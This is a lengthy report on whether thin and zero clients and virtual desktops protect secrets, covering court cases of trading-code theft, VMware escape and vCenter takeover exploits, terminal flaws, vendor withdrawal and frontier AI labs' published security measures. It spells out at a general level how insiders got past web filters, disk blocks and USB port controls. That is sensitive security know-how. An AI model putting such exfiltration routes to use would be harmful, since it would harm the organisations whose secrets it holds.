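Sellers talk about data protection more than the trading firms they describe do. The Ignis staff don't mention it. IDC, a market research firm, lists flexibility, rapid growth, central management of programs, disaster recovery and easier setup for new users as the benefits drawing trading groups to virtual desktops, but it doesn't list security.

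The two firms in HP's brochure that put protecting data first do a different kind of work. Redbrick handles back-office tasks for financial companies and had trouble keeping each client's records separate on local disks. Its employees now log in to a different virtual desktop for each client, switching several times a day if necessary. QuantumRoot writes automated trading software for hedge funds and needed to protect its code while hiring developers around the world. The developers work on computers in data centers in the United States and Europe, and can paste text into the company's network but not out of it.

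HP credits this protection to PCoIP, which sends only encrypted pictures, and tells buyers that hackers "don't stand a chance". QuantumRoot's rule on pasting shows why sending pictures alone isn't enough, because remote desktop software can also transfer clipboard contents unless an administrator restricts it.

### Trading from home

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices in 2020, traders had to work without four screens or a fast private network. The technology chief of a large bank told HPE that its expensive trading floors in London and New York now resembled data centers, full of PCs without people, where a cleaner could accidentally cut a connection. The bank's traders were presumably controlling these PCs from home, using them as remote workstations that sat on trading floors rather than in a data center.

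Compagnie Financière Tradition, a broker that arranges trades between banks, shipped equipment to some 600 people in March and April 2020 and built a login for remote staff. WatersTechnology's *Broker Tradition Shifts to Virtual Desktops* reports that the company was also handling more trades on some of its platforms and considering virtual desktops for everyone. This account, one of the few from the trade press, supports the sellers' claim that the pandemic pushed firms toward central computers, though Tradition was only considering the move.

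Other banks adopted virtual desktops for general staff. According to Intel, Intesa Sanpaolo Bank Romania deployed them so that employees could work from home. NETSCOUT's *U.S.-Based Bank achieves reliable remote VDI performance and faster troubleshooting* describes an American bank with more than 70 million customers whose remote staff kept reporting frozen desktops.

A remote desktop lets a trader at home run spreadsheets and order software beside the firm's servers instead of on a laptop, so only the picture crosses the home internet connection. The picture may still lag, particularly over a long distance. By August 2021 NVIDIA was also recommending powerful laptops to financial analysts and data scientists for work away from the office. Such a laptop is a thick client, so a firm that had removed the PCs from its desks could end up with models and data on portable disks.

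### What firms can buy in 2026

The products on sale in 2026 give traders remote access to the power of a high-end PC. Options, which runs technology for banks and hedge funds, sells the *HDI Solution*, which gives each user a 16-core processor, up to 192 gigabytes of memory and a separate GPU in a data center, and supports four to six 4K screens. Nutanix offers the shared alternative that Brett and O'Dowd tested. In a white paper on trader desktops, Nutanix cites regulation as a reason to modernize, including DORA, the European Union's law on the digital resilience of financial firms.

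It is much less clear how many traders have made the change. Brett and O'Dowd acknowledge that some firms have been reluctant to virtualize trading desktops because they fear slowing down Bloomberg. That reluctance, after more than fifteen years of such products, suggests that many traders still have a PC at or near the desk.

Options lets users connect from thin clients, laptops or personal devices and says this removes the security risk of keeping data on scattered machines. That is true of stored files, but a bank that buys zero clients for the office and allows personal laptops at home has the same security gap as the Defense Logistics Agency, whose staff may open their virtual desktops on a family PC.

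## How was trading code stolen despite controls on staff computers?

Companies that sell remote desktops to financial firms say that central computers protect secrets, a claim that can be checked against court records. The best documented thefts happened at quantitative trading firms, where programs decide what to buy and sell. As at AI labs, much of these firms' value lies in a small body of code and research, and the people who write it can leave for a rival that pays more.

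Most of the cases involve high-frequency trading, in which programs read prices and place orders at very high speed. In three cases between 2009 and 2011, the employer had blocked an obvious way of copying files, and the employee got around the block.

### Code sent over the web

Sergey Aleynikov joined Goldman Sachs in 2007 to work on its high-frequency trading software, which had grown out of a system the bank bought in 1999 for about $500 million. He had complete access to the source code, the human-readable form of the software. In the spring of 2009 he accepted a job at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up that had no trading software yet. His pay would rise from $400,000 a year to $1.2 million.

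In *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), Judge Eugene Fahey of New York's highest court described Goldman Sachs's controls. The bank forbade programmers to email code to themselves and blocked most websites where they could store it. From home they could only log in to their office desktop, which gave them "a window onto" that computer while the files stayed inside the bank. Remote desktop vendors sell much the same arrangement today.

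On June 5, 2009, his last day at Goldman, Aleynikov compressed and encrypted a large amount of trading code and uploaded it to a server in Germany. Goldman's web filter had not blocked the site, and he told the FBI that he had opened an account there for that reason. He then downloaded the code to his home computers.

About three weeks later, Goldman's security staff noticed two unauthorized transfers, of about 13 and 4.5 megabytes, and traced them to Aleynikov's work computer. He had deleted the copying commands from that computer's history, but a backup on Goldman's network showed both the copying and the attempt to hide it. The FBI arrested him on July 3.

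At a later trial, the engineer who designed one of the stolen programs testified that code in Teza's online account shared about a dozen of his design decisions. He also said the program did not depend on Goldman's other software, so another firm could use it easily. Teza's owner denied hiring Aleynikov in the hope that he would copy Goldman's code.

The legal case took almost nine years because the laws did not clearly cover copied code. A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010 under two statutes, one covering stolen "goods" and the other covering trade secrets related to a product made for interstate commerce. The trial judge, Denise Cote, had reasoned in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2010) that the trading system was such a product because Goldman built it to trade on national markets. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an appeals court reversed the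 conviction because code copied electronically was not a physical good, and a system Goldman never meant to sell was not a product for commerce.

New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015, but the judge set the verdict aside, partly because the code had never been on paper. A higher court restored the verdict in 2017. *Court Applies Pre-Digital Age Law to Digital Age Technology* (Russell and Neuner, 2018) reports that New York's top court unanimously upheld the conviction in May 2018, reasoning that a copy on a hard drive takes up physical space.

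### Code printed on paper

Eight days after Aleynikov's upload, Samarth Agrawal, an employee of the French bank Société Générale, carried trading code out of its New York office in a backpack. The bank had several methods of stopping computers with access to the code from copying it onto disks, Judge Reena Raggi wrote in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013). Agrawal pasted sections of the code into Word documents, numbered the files in sequence and printed them.

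The bank had spent several million dollars on its two high-frequency trading systems, which brought in more than $10 million a year. As an analyst, Agrawal had no access to the code of either. After he was promoted in April 2009 to run one of them, his supervisor had a programmer copy that system's code into a folder for him. The programmer also copied the code of three other systems by mistake, including the second trading system. The next day, a Saturday, Agrawal went to the office and printed more than a thousand pages. He printed hundreds more in August and September, mostly of the code copied by mistake.

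By then he was negotiating with Tower Research Capital, a New York hedge fund, which wanted him to build similar systems. It offered more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus 20% of the profits from a copy of one system and 10% from a copy of the other. He informally accepted in August but stayed at the bank until November, partly to collect a bonus. Before resigning, he deleted the Word documents and the extra code from the bank's computers.

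The FBI arrested Agrawal in April 2010, on the day he was due to start at Tower and ten months after the first printouts. Agents found thousands of pages at his home, indexed and filed. Raggi does not explain how the bank discovered the theft or what kind of computer Agrawal used.

Agrawal admitted at trial that he had taken the code home and shared some of it with Tower, but said he had first meant to work on it for the bank. The judge sentenced him to 36 months, below the 63 to 78 months that federal guidelines recommended. He appealed, relying on Aleynikov's successful appeal, but lost because prosecutors had identified the product as the securities the bank traded, which plainly moved in commerce, and because he had carried the code out on paper instead of sending a file.

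### Files copied to personal drives

Yihao Pu's case is the most useful for comparing controls because he stole from two employers that used different ones. He worked first at Tradeworx, a trading firm in New Jersey. Prosecutors describe the theft and the firm's controls in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois' *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (2015), which calls the firm "Company A". Tradeworx limited and monitored access to its networks, and supervisors watched what employees did. In March 2010, the day before he resigned, Pu downloaded thousands of files and copied them to a personal hard drive. They included the complete source code of a trading strategy and of the software that ran it.

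He then joined the trading firm Citadel in Chicago, which had stricter controls. The criminal complaint, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, says that Citadel disabled the ports on its computers, barred staff from encrypting files without approval, and gave each employee access only to the secrets their work required. It also restricted access to the source code of its trading algorithms.

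Pu's work computer was an ordinary one that ran its own operating system. According to prosecutors, from November 2010 he gave himself administrator rights on it, which let him use the USB ports again. He copied thousands of files to his own devices, including his phone, and encrypted the computer's operating system so that Citadel could not see what he was doing.

Citadel noticed in August 2011, more than nine months later. Its IT staff saw an unusually large amount of data and programs on Pu's user profile, according to Finextra's *Ex-Citadel staffer charged over code theft*, and found two virtual computers running on his machine. When Citadel questioned him, he claimed he had copied only academic papers and trivial data to his phone. He then took seven hard drives to a friend's apartment, and the friend threw six of them into a canal.

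Pu's lawyers disputed some of this. *Yihao Ben Pu's Submission in Aid of Sentencing* (Flachsbart, Gurland and O'Brien, 2014) says that Citadel itself set up the virtual computers, and that Pu took only "alpha data", the numbers that Citadel's prediction programs produced, because he had no access to their source code. A colleague, Sahil Uppal, did send him three code files that Uppal had written. Prosecutors also described most of what Pu took from Citadel as data rather than code.

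The difference affected his sentence. The trial judge put the intended loss at about $12.2 million, of which $10.1 million was Citadel's estimate of what its stolen secrets had cost to develop. The defense said Citadel had counted the cost of writing code that Pu never possessed. Both sides agreed that neither firm had lost money through his use of the material, and Pu had lost $40,000 trading on the data himself. The judge gave him three years in prison and ordered restitution of $759,649. An appeals court threw out both decisions in 2016 because the facts did not support the loss figure and Citadel's investigation costs lacked a complete accounting (Justia, *United States v. Pu*). The trial court then halved the prison term, leaving Pu six more months to serve, according to Law360's *Ex-Citadel Analyst's Prison Term Halved In Secrets Row*.

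David Newman also used USB drives to steal code from WH Trading, a smaller Chicago firm. Over five months in late 2013 and early 2014, he copied all of the firm's proprietary code, more than 400,000 files, to several drives. He had set up his own company to compete with WH Trading. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois.

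Kang Gao, an analyst at the hedge fund Two Sigma, was planning to move to Citadel when the Manhattan district attorney had him arrested. Carrier Management (2014) reported that investigators had received a recording of his exit interview, so he was under suspicion before he left. He pleaded guilty to one count of unlawful duplication of computer-related material for stealing trading models. Reuters reported that he could expect ten months in prison.

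| Case | What the employee took | Computer on the desk | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs, 2009 | More than 500,000 lines of trading code | Ordinary desktop | Security staff found the transfers about three weeks later |
| Agrawal, Société Générale, 2009 | Thousands of printed pages of code | Not established | Not established |
| Pu, Tradeworx, 2010 | Complete code for a strategy and the software that ran it | Not established | Not established |
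| Pu, Citadel, 2010–11 | Output data and three code files | Ordinary computer with its ports disabled | IT staff saw unusual data on his profile after nine months |
| Newman, WH Trading, 2013–14 | More than 400,000 files, including all the firm's code | Not established | Not established |
| Gao, Two Sigma, charged in 2014 | Trading models | Not established | Before he left the firm |

The prison terms were short compared with what the thieves hoped to gain. The longest sentence to stand was Agrawal's three years, and he had a job offer worth more than $500,000 plus a share of profits. In September 2026 a judge sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to a day less than a year for stealing AI trade secrets (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A firm should not rely much on the threat of prosecution in place of its own controls.

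### Knowledge and tampering

Departing employees also take what they remember. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders who had moved there, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. Jane Street said they were using its highly profitable options strategy. The dispute concerned what the traders knew about the strategy rather than copied files, and the defendants denied that this knowledge was a trade secret.

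The two sides settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms, so no court decided how to separate a trader's general skill from the firm's secrets. An early hearing had already revealed that Jane Street's secret strategy traded options in India.

Agrawal's theft partly belongs here too. He gave Tower's programmers detailed handwritten descriptions of the system he wanted them to build. The programmer who had written the original for Société Générale called some of these notes a "simplified rewriting of the code in human language". Agrawal could consult the printouts at home, but someone who knew a system well could write much of such a description from memory.

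The most notable new case at a trading firm in 2025 concerned tampering rather than theft. That September, federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu with secretly manipulating investment models to make their returns look better than they were, allegedly raising his pay by millions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) identifies his employer as Two Sigma and dates the alleged fraud to between November 2021 and August 2023. The alleged method doesn't require taking files out of the building, so a firm would have to look for it by reviewing changes to its models.

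### Which thefts would a terminal have blocked?

Suppose each of these people had worked at a zero client that accepted no storage devices, blocked copying and pasting between the remote computer and anything outside it, and connected to a remote computer with no internet connection.

Newman's method and Pu's at Citadel would both have failed on a terminal, because they needed a computer that would write to a personal drive. Citadel blocked ports through a setting that anyone with administrator rights could undo, on a machine Pu controlled for months. A terminal's port settings sit on separate equipment, so administrator rights on the remote desktop do not automatically change them. The protection isn't complete, since the Los Alamos testers found that they could defeat the USB block on a Sun Ray. Citadel also questioned Pu about an unauthorized file-sharing program, which could have run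 on a remote desktop with internet access too.

A zero client would not have stopped Aleynikov. His upload ran on a computer that could reach both the code and the web, and he could have typed the same commands into that computer from a zero client, or from home through Goldman's "window". Cutting the computer's internet connection would have stopped him. A less drastic fix would have been a filter that allowed only approved sites, since Goldman blocked only the storage sites it knew about and he used one it didn't know. Programmers need outside documentation and open-source code, so a firm that cuts the connection has to give them another computer for browsing.

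Aleynikov's two transfers came to about 18 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up more than 50,000 times as much space, so an alarm set to detect weights leaving an AI lab's data center could easily miss training code or a research memo uploaded the same way.

A stateless terminal would not have stopped Agrawal from printing the code. He copied it from one program to another inside the bank's own system, which a block on pasting to the outside does not prevent. Blocked ports would not have stopped the printing either, just as they did not stop the paper leaks from classified networks. The bank could have disabled printing on machines that handled trading code, or set an alert for large jobs, since more than a thousand pages printed on a Saturday should be easy to notice.

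Limits on who could open the code protected more of it than rules about ports did. Pu took all of the source code at Tradeworx, where he could open it. He couldn't open it at Citadel, and although he got around the port block there, he left with output data and a few files from a colleague. Agrawal got the code of the second trading system only because a programmer put it in the wrong folder. This evidence is thin, since it covers only two people and Pu's defense had an interest in stressing how little he could reach. But it suggests that a firm choosing between new terminals and a careful review of who can open which code should start with the review.

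### Thefts that leave no court file

Court cases are a poor sample of what happens inside trading firms. When a blocked port stops someone from copying a file, that person may give up, and no prosecutor hears about it. Thefts that nobody notices don't reach court either.

Whether a known theft reaches court depends on the employer and the prosecutor. Carrier Management reported that the Manhattan district attorney had begun bringing criminal charges over disputes that firms had previously treated as breaches of contract. Gao was the fourth Wall Street analyst or programmer in that crackdown. A run of cases in one city can therefore reflect a prosecutor's priorities as much as a rise in theft.

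None of these thefts is known to have involved a zero client, but this is weak evidence that zero clients prevent theft, because the records establish the type of computer in only two cases, Goldman's and Citadel's. If one in ten trading programmers used a zero client, and zero clients did nothing to prevent theft, there would still be an 81% chance that both cases involved ordinary computers (0.9 × 0.9). Even if half of the programmers used them, the chance would be 25%.

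The cases are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail. Goldman's list of blocked sites had a gap, Société Générale guarded its disks but not its printers, and Citadel relied on a setting that a user could reverse. Other firms can check their own networks for the same weaknesses. Court files cannot show how often the same controls worked, at these firms or at others.

A firm's own logs could fill part of that gap. They could show how often staff plug in a blocked drive, how many uploads the web filter stops, and whether the same people then try the printer. An organization that records these numbers for some months before it installs terminals, and continues afterwards, would have better evidence about its own staff than these prosecutions provide.

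## What can fail in the terminals and the servers behind them?

An intruder who wants the files on a thousand PCs has to break into each one or take over an account that administers them all. Once an organization moves those desktops to a server room, the intruder needs to control only the few systems that run them.

Four shared systems matter most. The table gives a judgement from their design of what each would let an intruder do.

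| System | What it does | What someone who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Connection broker | Matches each user to a remote computer | Open another person's desktop, or lock everyone out |
| Virtualization software | Runs many virtual desktops on one server | Read the memory and disk of every desktop on that server |
| Master image | Holds the copy of Windows and its programs from which the system makes each virtual desktop | Put malware on every desktop the next time the system rebuilds them |
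| Terminal management console | Sends settings to the terminals | Reopen the USB ports on all of them |

Each system also has administrators who hold these powers legitimately, as Snowden did at NSA. Los Alamos planned locked racks and a two-person rule for its server room, but those measures cover only people who touch the hardware. Administrators normally manage brokers and virtualization software over the network from their own desks, so a two-person rule for them has to be enforced in software, with one administrator proposing a change and another approving it.

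The master image is also a large part of the appeal of virtual desktops. A fresh copy at each login removes malware that a user picked up the day before, and an administrator can update the image once for everyone, but a mistake in it also reaches everyone.

Remote workstations avoid some of this risk because a flaw in virtualization software can't expose neighboring desktops, but they still share the broker and the terminal console.

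### Leftover data on shared servers

*Analysis of Terminal Server Architectures for Thin Clients* (Balmer and Irvine, 2000) examined whether terminals could work on a network that carried several classification levels, like the one the Naval Postgraduate School, where Irvine taught, was building. The concern was storage reuse, in which a malicious program hides secret data somewhere that nobody clears and an accomplice who logs in later at a lower level collects it. A PC has many such places, including its memory, graphics memory, firmware chips and hard drive. Windows NT even had to write to its startup disk.

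A terminal that doesn't run Windows mostly solves this problem at the desk, but Balmer and Irvine found it again on the server. The commercial terminal servers of the time ran many people's sessions on one machine with weak separation between them, and left cached data in files on its disk. A user working on secret files could unknowingly run a program that copied those files to where a user with a lower clearance could read them.

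They compared seven network layouts and judged three secure. Every layout with a single shared server failed, even with strong protection for the traffic to it. A separate server for each classification level also failed if the traffic lacked that protection. Separate servers passed when a highly trusted machine carried all their traffic, or when each had an add-in security card. With enough levels and compartments, a site using either layout might need more terminal servers than PCs.

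The third secure layout used virtualization software that evaluators could trust to keep the levels apart on one machine. Balmer and Irvine called this layout ideal but hypothetical, partly because Intel's Pentium processor could not support it.

Processors have since gained the necessary features, and SecureView depends on them. A modern virtual desktop system can give each user a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Windows and delete that machine after the session. This largely answers the worry about leftover files. The demand for trustworthy virtualization software is harder to meet, as attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed.

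Sandia National Laboratories tried to solve the separation problem with hardware. Hankins's *Trusted Gate Closes on Thin-Client Computer Network Security Holes* describes a plan from about 1999 for a "trusted gate" between the servers and the terminals. Its circuits would switch a user from one network to another, so that a virus from the internet could not spread to classified files. It was also meant to block covert channels, which are hidden ways for programs to signal to each other. The team planned to show one network at a time at first, and later several security levels on one screen.

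John Burns, the project manager, estimated that thin clients with the right security tools could cut costs by 75 to 80 percent, but the team had only just begun the work. He also warned that carelessness often creates security holes. A switch with a separate terminal for each network now does much of what Sandia wanted from its first phase. Showing several security levels together still usually depends on software, as in SecureView.

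### Breaking out of a virtual machine

Virtual desktops can share a server safely only if code in one virtual machine cannot reach the others. In March 2025 Broadcom patched three flaws in VMware ESXi, its software for running virtual machines, that together let code get past this barrier. Attackers were already using all three.

Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* describes how an attacker with administrator rights inside one virtual machine can use the three flaws to reach the others on the same ESXi server. Each virtual machine has a supporting process called VMX, which ESXi confines so that it cannot touch the rest of the server. One flaw, rated 7.1 on the standard severity scale of 0 to 10, leaks data from the VMX process's memory. Another, rated 9.3, lets the attacker run code as that process. The third, rated 8.2, lets the attacker write into the core of ESXi and escape the confinement.

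Huntress, a security company, found a toolkit that it believes, with moderate confidence, exploits these three flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026), a Chinese group probably had a working version more than a year before the flaws became public. If so, prompt patching would not have protected the group's early targets.

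The attacks were still continuing eleven months after the patch. In February 2026 attackers broke into a web server at a telecommunications company in Southeast Asia, then moved from its virtual machine to the ESXi server hosting it and installed malware, according to IMDA's *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's media and communications regulator. The same month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that ransomware groups were exploiting one of the flaws, ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns VMware ESXi Vulnerability Is Being Exploited in Ransomware Campaigns* (2026) reports.

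The telecom attack began at a web server, and the attackers Huntress studied came in through a hacked VPN, according to Security Affairs. Neither route passed through a staff terminal, so replacing the desk PCs would not have closed either one. An attacker who started from a virtual desktop would need administrator rights on that desktop. Office workers seldom have them, but software developers and researchers often do.

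On November 24, 2026, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026) announced 23 more flaws across VMware's products. PCQuest's *VMware’s 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* (2026) reports that two of them, each with a severity score of 9.8, could let an attacker run code on the server itself. Another is in the virtual USB controller, although on servers an attack through it is still confined to VMX. PCQuest had no evidence of attacks using the new flaws. Two flaws in one version of ESX (the new name for ESXi) still had no patch.

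### Taking over the management server

An attacker who controls the system that manages all the virtual machines doesn't have to escape from one. Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026) describes how a suspected Chinese espionage group took over an instance of vCenter, VMware's management system.

The group entered through a previously unknown flaw in BeyondTrust's Remote Support product. It moved to internal Linux machines that had no security monitoring software, and from there attacked vCenter through another previously unknown flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and exploitable without a password. The attackers created an administrator account and copied the database containing the key that vCenter uses to sign login tokens. With that key they could forge a login for any user and bypass multi-factor authentication.

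They then went to a server running virtual machines and copied a Windows network's account database directly from a virtual machine's disk. Help Net Security dates the attacks to early September 2026 at the latest. Broadcom released a fix on November 19.

The same access would have let the attackers copy the disk of a virtual desktop. Its user would have seen nothing unusual on the terminal, and no USB block or printing rule would have applied, because the attackers would have been reading the disk from underneath Windows. The attackers got in through the support tool and probably took data out through it too. An organization can reduce the danger by keeping its management servers on a network that ordinary desktops and support tools cannot reach.

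Even prompt administrators may have little time to respond. On July 29, 2026, Broadcom disclosed another vCenter flaw, this one in the service that collects logs, and investigators saw compromised systems five days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* reports 361 victim addresses in 47 countries. About 95% of those addresses had appeared by August 5.

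Another flaw affected logging. Intruder's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026) quotes VMware's description, that a malicious administrator could "perform certain operations without them being logged". The flaw's severity score is only 2.7, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights to use it, but that is little reassurance to an organization that worries about its own administrators. The usual precaution, copying logs to a separate system, doesn't help if the server never writes the entry.

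A Chinese espionage group used this VMware ESX flaw to hide its work during an intrusion in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026). Broadcom patched the flaw that July, and in October CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws.

### Flaws in the terminals

Terminals have had serious flaws too, though fewer are known to have led to attacks. "Local" in the table means the attacker needs access to the device's own system, usually by being at the terminal or already having a foothold on it.

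| Product | Flaw | Severity | Access needed | Used in attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell ThinOS 10, 2025 | Bypass of a security mechanism | 9.6 | Network, plus some action by a user | CISA recorded none as of August 28, 2025 |
| Dell ThinOS 10, 2025 | Two ways to gain higher privileges | 8.4 and 7.8 | Local | Not established |
| Dell ThinOS 10, 2026 | Unauthorized access | High impact | Local, with a low-level account | Not established |
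| IGEL OS 10, 2025 | Secure Boot bypass | 4.6 | Physical | Yes |
| PCoIP zero clients, 2020 | Flaws in the networking code | Critical, by Dell's rating | Network | Not established |

ThinOS is Dell's operating system for thin clients. In its *Warning* (2025), the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium urged users to install the 2025 ThinOS patches with the highest priority. An attacker could exploit the more serious flaw without an account or physical access to the building, although CISA's assessment, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, found no exploitation two days after disclosure. Stack.watch's *Dell ThinOS 10 Improper Access Control Before 2605_10.2518* (2026) lists another flaw, from August 2026.

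Another advisory, Dell's *DSA-2026-056* (2026), shows how much software a "thin" device can contain. It announces patches for Google Chrome, the encryption library OpenSSL and the file-sharing program Samba in ThinOS. Each such component needs updates, as it does on a PC.

The flaw in IGEL's operating system for thin clients has the lowest score in the table, but it is the one that attackers are known to have used. Secure Boot stops a computer from starting software without a trusted signature. In version 10, the core of IGEL's system had a valid signature but did not properly check the rest, so an attacker at the machine could start an altered copy of the system.

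IGEL's *ISN 2025-22* (2025) says that the flaw does not affect versions 11 and 12 and that the company had already stopped maintaining version 10. CISA still added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, with a deadline of November 4, 2025, according to stack.watch's *IGEL OS SecureBoot Bypass via igel-flash-driver Signature Verification Flaw*. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101462* (2025) says that the attacks were against Windows users. This is probably because ordinary PCs also trust the signature on IGEL's startup software, so an attacker can use that software to start someone else's Windows machine. The attacks may not have involved any IGEL terminals.

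PCoIP zero clients were among the many devices affected by Ripple20, a set of flaws in networking code that manufacturers had bought from Treck. Dell issued a critical advisory for the Tera2 chip, which PCoIP terminals use. In *Advisory on Ripple20 security vulnerabilities*, van der Meulen (2020) told Teradici's customers to update their firmware. The same code ran on the cards in remote workstations, so both ends of the connection had the flaws.

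Later problems were smaller. Vulners lists one that could disable a terminal and another in which the terminals did not fully check the identity of a server used to reach Amazon's cloud desktops. iTnews' *HP patches critical bugs in Teradici PCoIP software* reports that HP fixed three critical flaws in PCoIP software in 2022, but those affected programs that run on ordinary computers.

An attacker who controlled a terminal's firmware could record the screen and every keystroke during a session.

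The console that manages the terminals is a more attractive target than any single terminal. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found that an ordinary user of Dell's Wyse Management Suite could become an administrator with access to every connected device. Dell fixed that flaw, which scored 8.8 for severity, in version 5.5. In June 2026 Dell's *DSA-2026-225* (2026) disclosed another flaw, scoring 9.8, that could let an attacker run code on the management server. This flaw affected version 5.5 too, so customers who had installed that version for the earlier fix needed to update again.

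### When every desk stops at once

When a PC breaks, one person stops working, but if a broker fails, nobody can log in, and if shared storage fails, everyone may lose their session. Whether central desktops are worse overall depends on how often the broker or storage fails.

Suppose an office has 500 people, and each PC fails once every four years and takes a working day to replace. The office loses 1,000 hours of work a year. If a central failure stops all 500 people, a central system loses less work than those PCs only when its unplanned downtime during working hours totals less than about two hours a year. These figures are invented, but an organization can substitute its own repair records.

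An office can work around one person without a working terminal, but a trading floor or an air operations center may have to stop work if all its screens fail.

Spare servers and brokers protect against hardware faults, but not against a bad setting or faulty master image that an administrator sends to every machine. In the trader system that Brett and O'Dowd projected, losing one of the 16 servers would interrupt about 30 people, and the other 15 could take over their desktops.

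Certificates can cause the same problem. If the broker's certificate expires unnoticed, every terminal on HP's strictest setting will refuse to connect.

Ransomware can cause a longer outage, because encrypting an ESXi server's disks disables every virtual machine on it. An organization needs backups that its virtualization administrators cannot delete, since an attacker may be using one of their accounts.

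PCs can fail together as well. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Virtual desktops running the same software could crash too, but administrators could repair them from the server room. A few PCs kept on a different network, with different software, would let essential staff keep working through either kind of failure.

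### When the supplier leaves

Terminals, brokers and remote display protocols have to work together, so a buyer depends heavily on the company that makes them. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and later discontinued the Sun Ray terminal. The Defense Intelligence Agency had given Sun Rays to thousands of analysts, and physicists at Los Alamos had chosen them in 2008.

PCoIP is now going the same way. HP bought Teradici in 2021 and announced in April 2026 that it was withdrawing most of the resulting products. ITdaily's *HP buries VDI ambitions despite earlier acquisition* said the purchase now looked like a flop. The dates below come mainly from HP's notice, which ClearCube's *What's Planned for PCoIP, Tera2 Zero Clients* (2026) reproduces.

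| Product | Sales | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tera1 zero clients | Ended | Ended December 31, 2016 |
| Tera2 zero clients | HP planned to stop at the end of 2024; ClearCube still sells them | Until December 31, 2029 |
| Trusted Zero Clients | Ended April 9, 2026 | No new updates; support for the last version ended October 31, 2026 |
| HP Anyware, the PCoIP software | Ended May 7, 2026 | Until October 31, 2029 for customers with multi-year terms |
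| Amazon's PCoIP virtual desktops | Closed to new customers from July 31, 2026 | Until October 31, 2027 |

The Trusted Zero Client was the newer model. In late 2024 the remote-access company Leostream was still presenting it as an option for customers moving off Tera2. HP stopped selling it about fifteen months after the planned end of Tera2 sales, so customers who switched to it would soon have had to find another replacement.

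ClearCube says it is now the only source of Tera2 zero clients, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A terminal bought at the end of 2026 would have about three years of support left. After that, nobody is committed to fixing another flaw like Ripple20. The risk would be lower on an isolated classified network than on an office network connected to the internet, but the terminals would still be exposed to anyone already inside the isolated network.

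Amazon's customers have less time. AWS's *PCoIP-based WorkSpaces Personal end of support* gives HP's withdrawal as the reason and applies the 2027 deadline to its government regions too. Amazon is moving users to its own protocol, DCV, but the zero clients have PCoIP built into their hardware and can't switch, so customers have to replace them.

Replacements are available. *10ZiG and Leostream team up after the HP Anyware exit* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the two companies are combining 10ZiG's thin and zero clients with Leostream's remote access software. HP will keep selling its Z Remote Graphics Software to some workstation customers. ClearCube also sells "Zero+" terminals, which are thin clients despite their name because they run Linux. A buyer replacing a PCoIP terminal with one should ask for a new volatility statement and plan for more frequent updates.

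The change also affects the remote workstations. With PCoIP, the add-in card could send the display without putting the workstation on the office network. Software replacements run on the workstation itself, and ClearCube warns that they don't provide this separation automatically. It suggests giving each workstation two network connections and using one only for the remote display.

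## What have frontier AI labs done or planned for staff computers?

None of the five leading US labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has publicly described giving its researchers zero clients or thin clients. All five have published something about how they protect their models, but these documents mostly cover the servers that hold the weights and contain much less about staff computers.

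The most direct public evidence about staff computers comes from *Security*, a conference talk that Lisa Thiergart gave on May 30, 2025. She said that model weights were "sometimes" still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that she expected labs to scale this back until the weights were only in data centers. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with the labs' security staff, so she was in a position to know. But she did not name any labs or say how common the practice was or which models she meant. They could have been small experimental models or flagships, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on the disk of an expensive laptop. The remark is also more than a year old, and the labs may have removed the weights from those laptops since.

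### What the five labs have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes the company's research servers at the time. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research weights. The research environment could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. A filter of this kind would have stopped Sergey Aleynikov's upload from Goldman Sachs.

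The company tightened these arrangements the following year. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved outside connections. It also let staff discuss certain projects only with colleagues on the same project. An offline computer in a locked room prevents uploads better than a terminal with a live connection. Neither account shows what kind of computer an ordinary OpenAI researcher has at their desk.

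Anthropic has come closest to describing a locked-down staff computer. In May 2025, it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 measures that included allowing only approved programs to run on staff devices. It also required two people to authorize access to weights and began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Restricting programs makes a laptop much harder to infect, but the laptop still has a disk, and a thief can do a lot with approved programs. Anthropic designed these measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders.

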